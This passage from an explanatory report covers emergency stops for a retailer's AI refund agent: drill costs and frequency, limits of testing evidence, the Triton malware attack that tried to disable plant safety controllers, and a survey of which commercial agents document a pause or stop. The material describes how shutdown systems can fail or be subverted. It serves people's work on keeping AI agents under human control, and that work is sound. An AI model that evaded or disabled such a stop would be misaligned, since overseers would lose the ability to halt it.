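If the drill halts the agent for five minutes at full load, it delays 1,000 refunds. At 10 cents each in complaints and staff time, that costs 100 euros. Changing from monthly to weekly drills adds 40 drills a year, or 4,000 euros, and reduces the chance that the stop fails by 1.6 percentage points. A failed stop that lets the agent run for another hour costs 480,000 euros. With one emergency every two years, the extra drills save about 3,800 euros a year on average, which is roughly what they cost. At night, with a tenth of the traffic, they would cost only 400 euros. The retailer should still hold some drills at the busiest time of day, because night drills may not reveal failures caused by a crowded network.

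According to DGUV, the machine standard requires automatic tests for one type of control system at least 100 times as often as the safety function is needed, unless the test runs at the moment of need and prevents the hazard. At that ratio, a stop that the retailer needs every two years would be tested about once a week.

Drills are better at finding faults than at proving that there are none. After a year of successful weekly drills, the retailer can conclude from the rule of three only that the stop fails less than about 6 percent of the time. Confirming a failure rate below 0.5 percent would take 600 successful drills, or more than eleven years. By then the retailer would have changed the software thousands of times, and the early drills would be weak evidence about the current version. A claim that a software stop is 99.5 percent reliable is therefore probably based on a formula rather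 than experience.

### An attack on the safety controllers

ISO 13849-1 doesn't cover IT security, although DGUV reports that the current edition mentions that it can affect safety functions. A 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia showed how serious this effect can be. The plant had separate computers, called safety controllers, to shut the process down if it became dangerous. Attackers reached the workstation that engineers used to program them and tried to change the controllers with malware now known as Triton.

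FireEye, the security company that investigated, reported that some controllers shut the process down when a check between their redundant processors failed. The plant's owner then looked for the cause and found the malware. If the check had not failed, the attackers might have disabled the protection while the plant appeared to run normally, leaving it without a working shutdown system in a later accident.

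The plant's safety controllers were separate from the ordinary controls, but somebody could still change their software over a network because the physical key switch that could block reprogramming was set to allow it. The retailer therefore needs to do more than separate the stop from the agent. It should also require two people to approve any change to the stop function and give the agent's programs no network route to the computer where those changes are made.

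The failed check was useful because the controllers responded to it by shutting down. The gate can likewise refuse all payments if its own code or settings differ from the approved version. Khan's gate already stays closed if it restarts and finds a corrupted entry in the middle of its log, because the log may no longer show every run that someone cancelled. An attacker can exploit this behavior to stop the refunds, but that is much less harmful than being able to keep them going.

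Some protection should not depend on the retailer's software. A daily payment limit at the bank would still apply even if an attacker controlled the button, the gate and the renewal service.

### Stop options in agents on the market

Companies that buy an agent instead of building one depend on whatever stop its developer provides. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found documentation of a way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others can act autonomously but had no documented stop: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agents.

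Some business platforms can only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment, so a needless stop disrupts every agent. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to intervene between the first instruction and the end of the task.

Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and did not test the agents, so some agents may have undocumented stops and some documented stops may not work. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers sent substantive comments. The products have probably changed since, so the figures are a better guide to what developers disclosed at the time than to what their agents can do now.

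There is also little public evidence on how reliable the documented stops are. The index found no information about outside testing for 23 of the 30 agents, and no disclosed results from internal safety tests for 25. A customer therefore can't learn from these documents how often a stop fails or how long it takes. Before connecting such an agent to a bank account, the retailer should run its own drill and keep the bank key behind a gate that the retailer controls.
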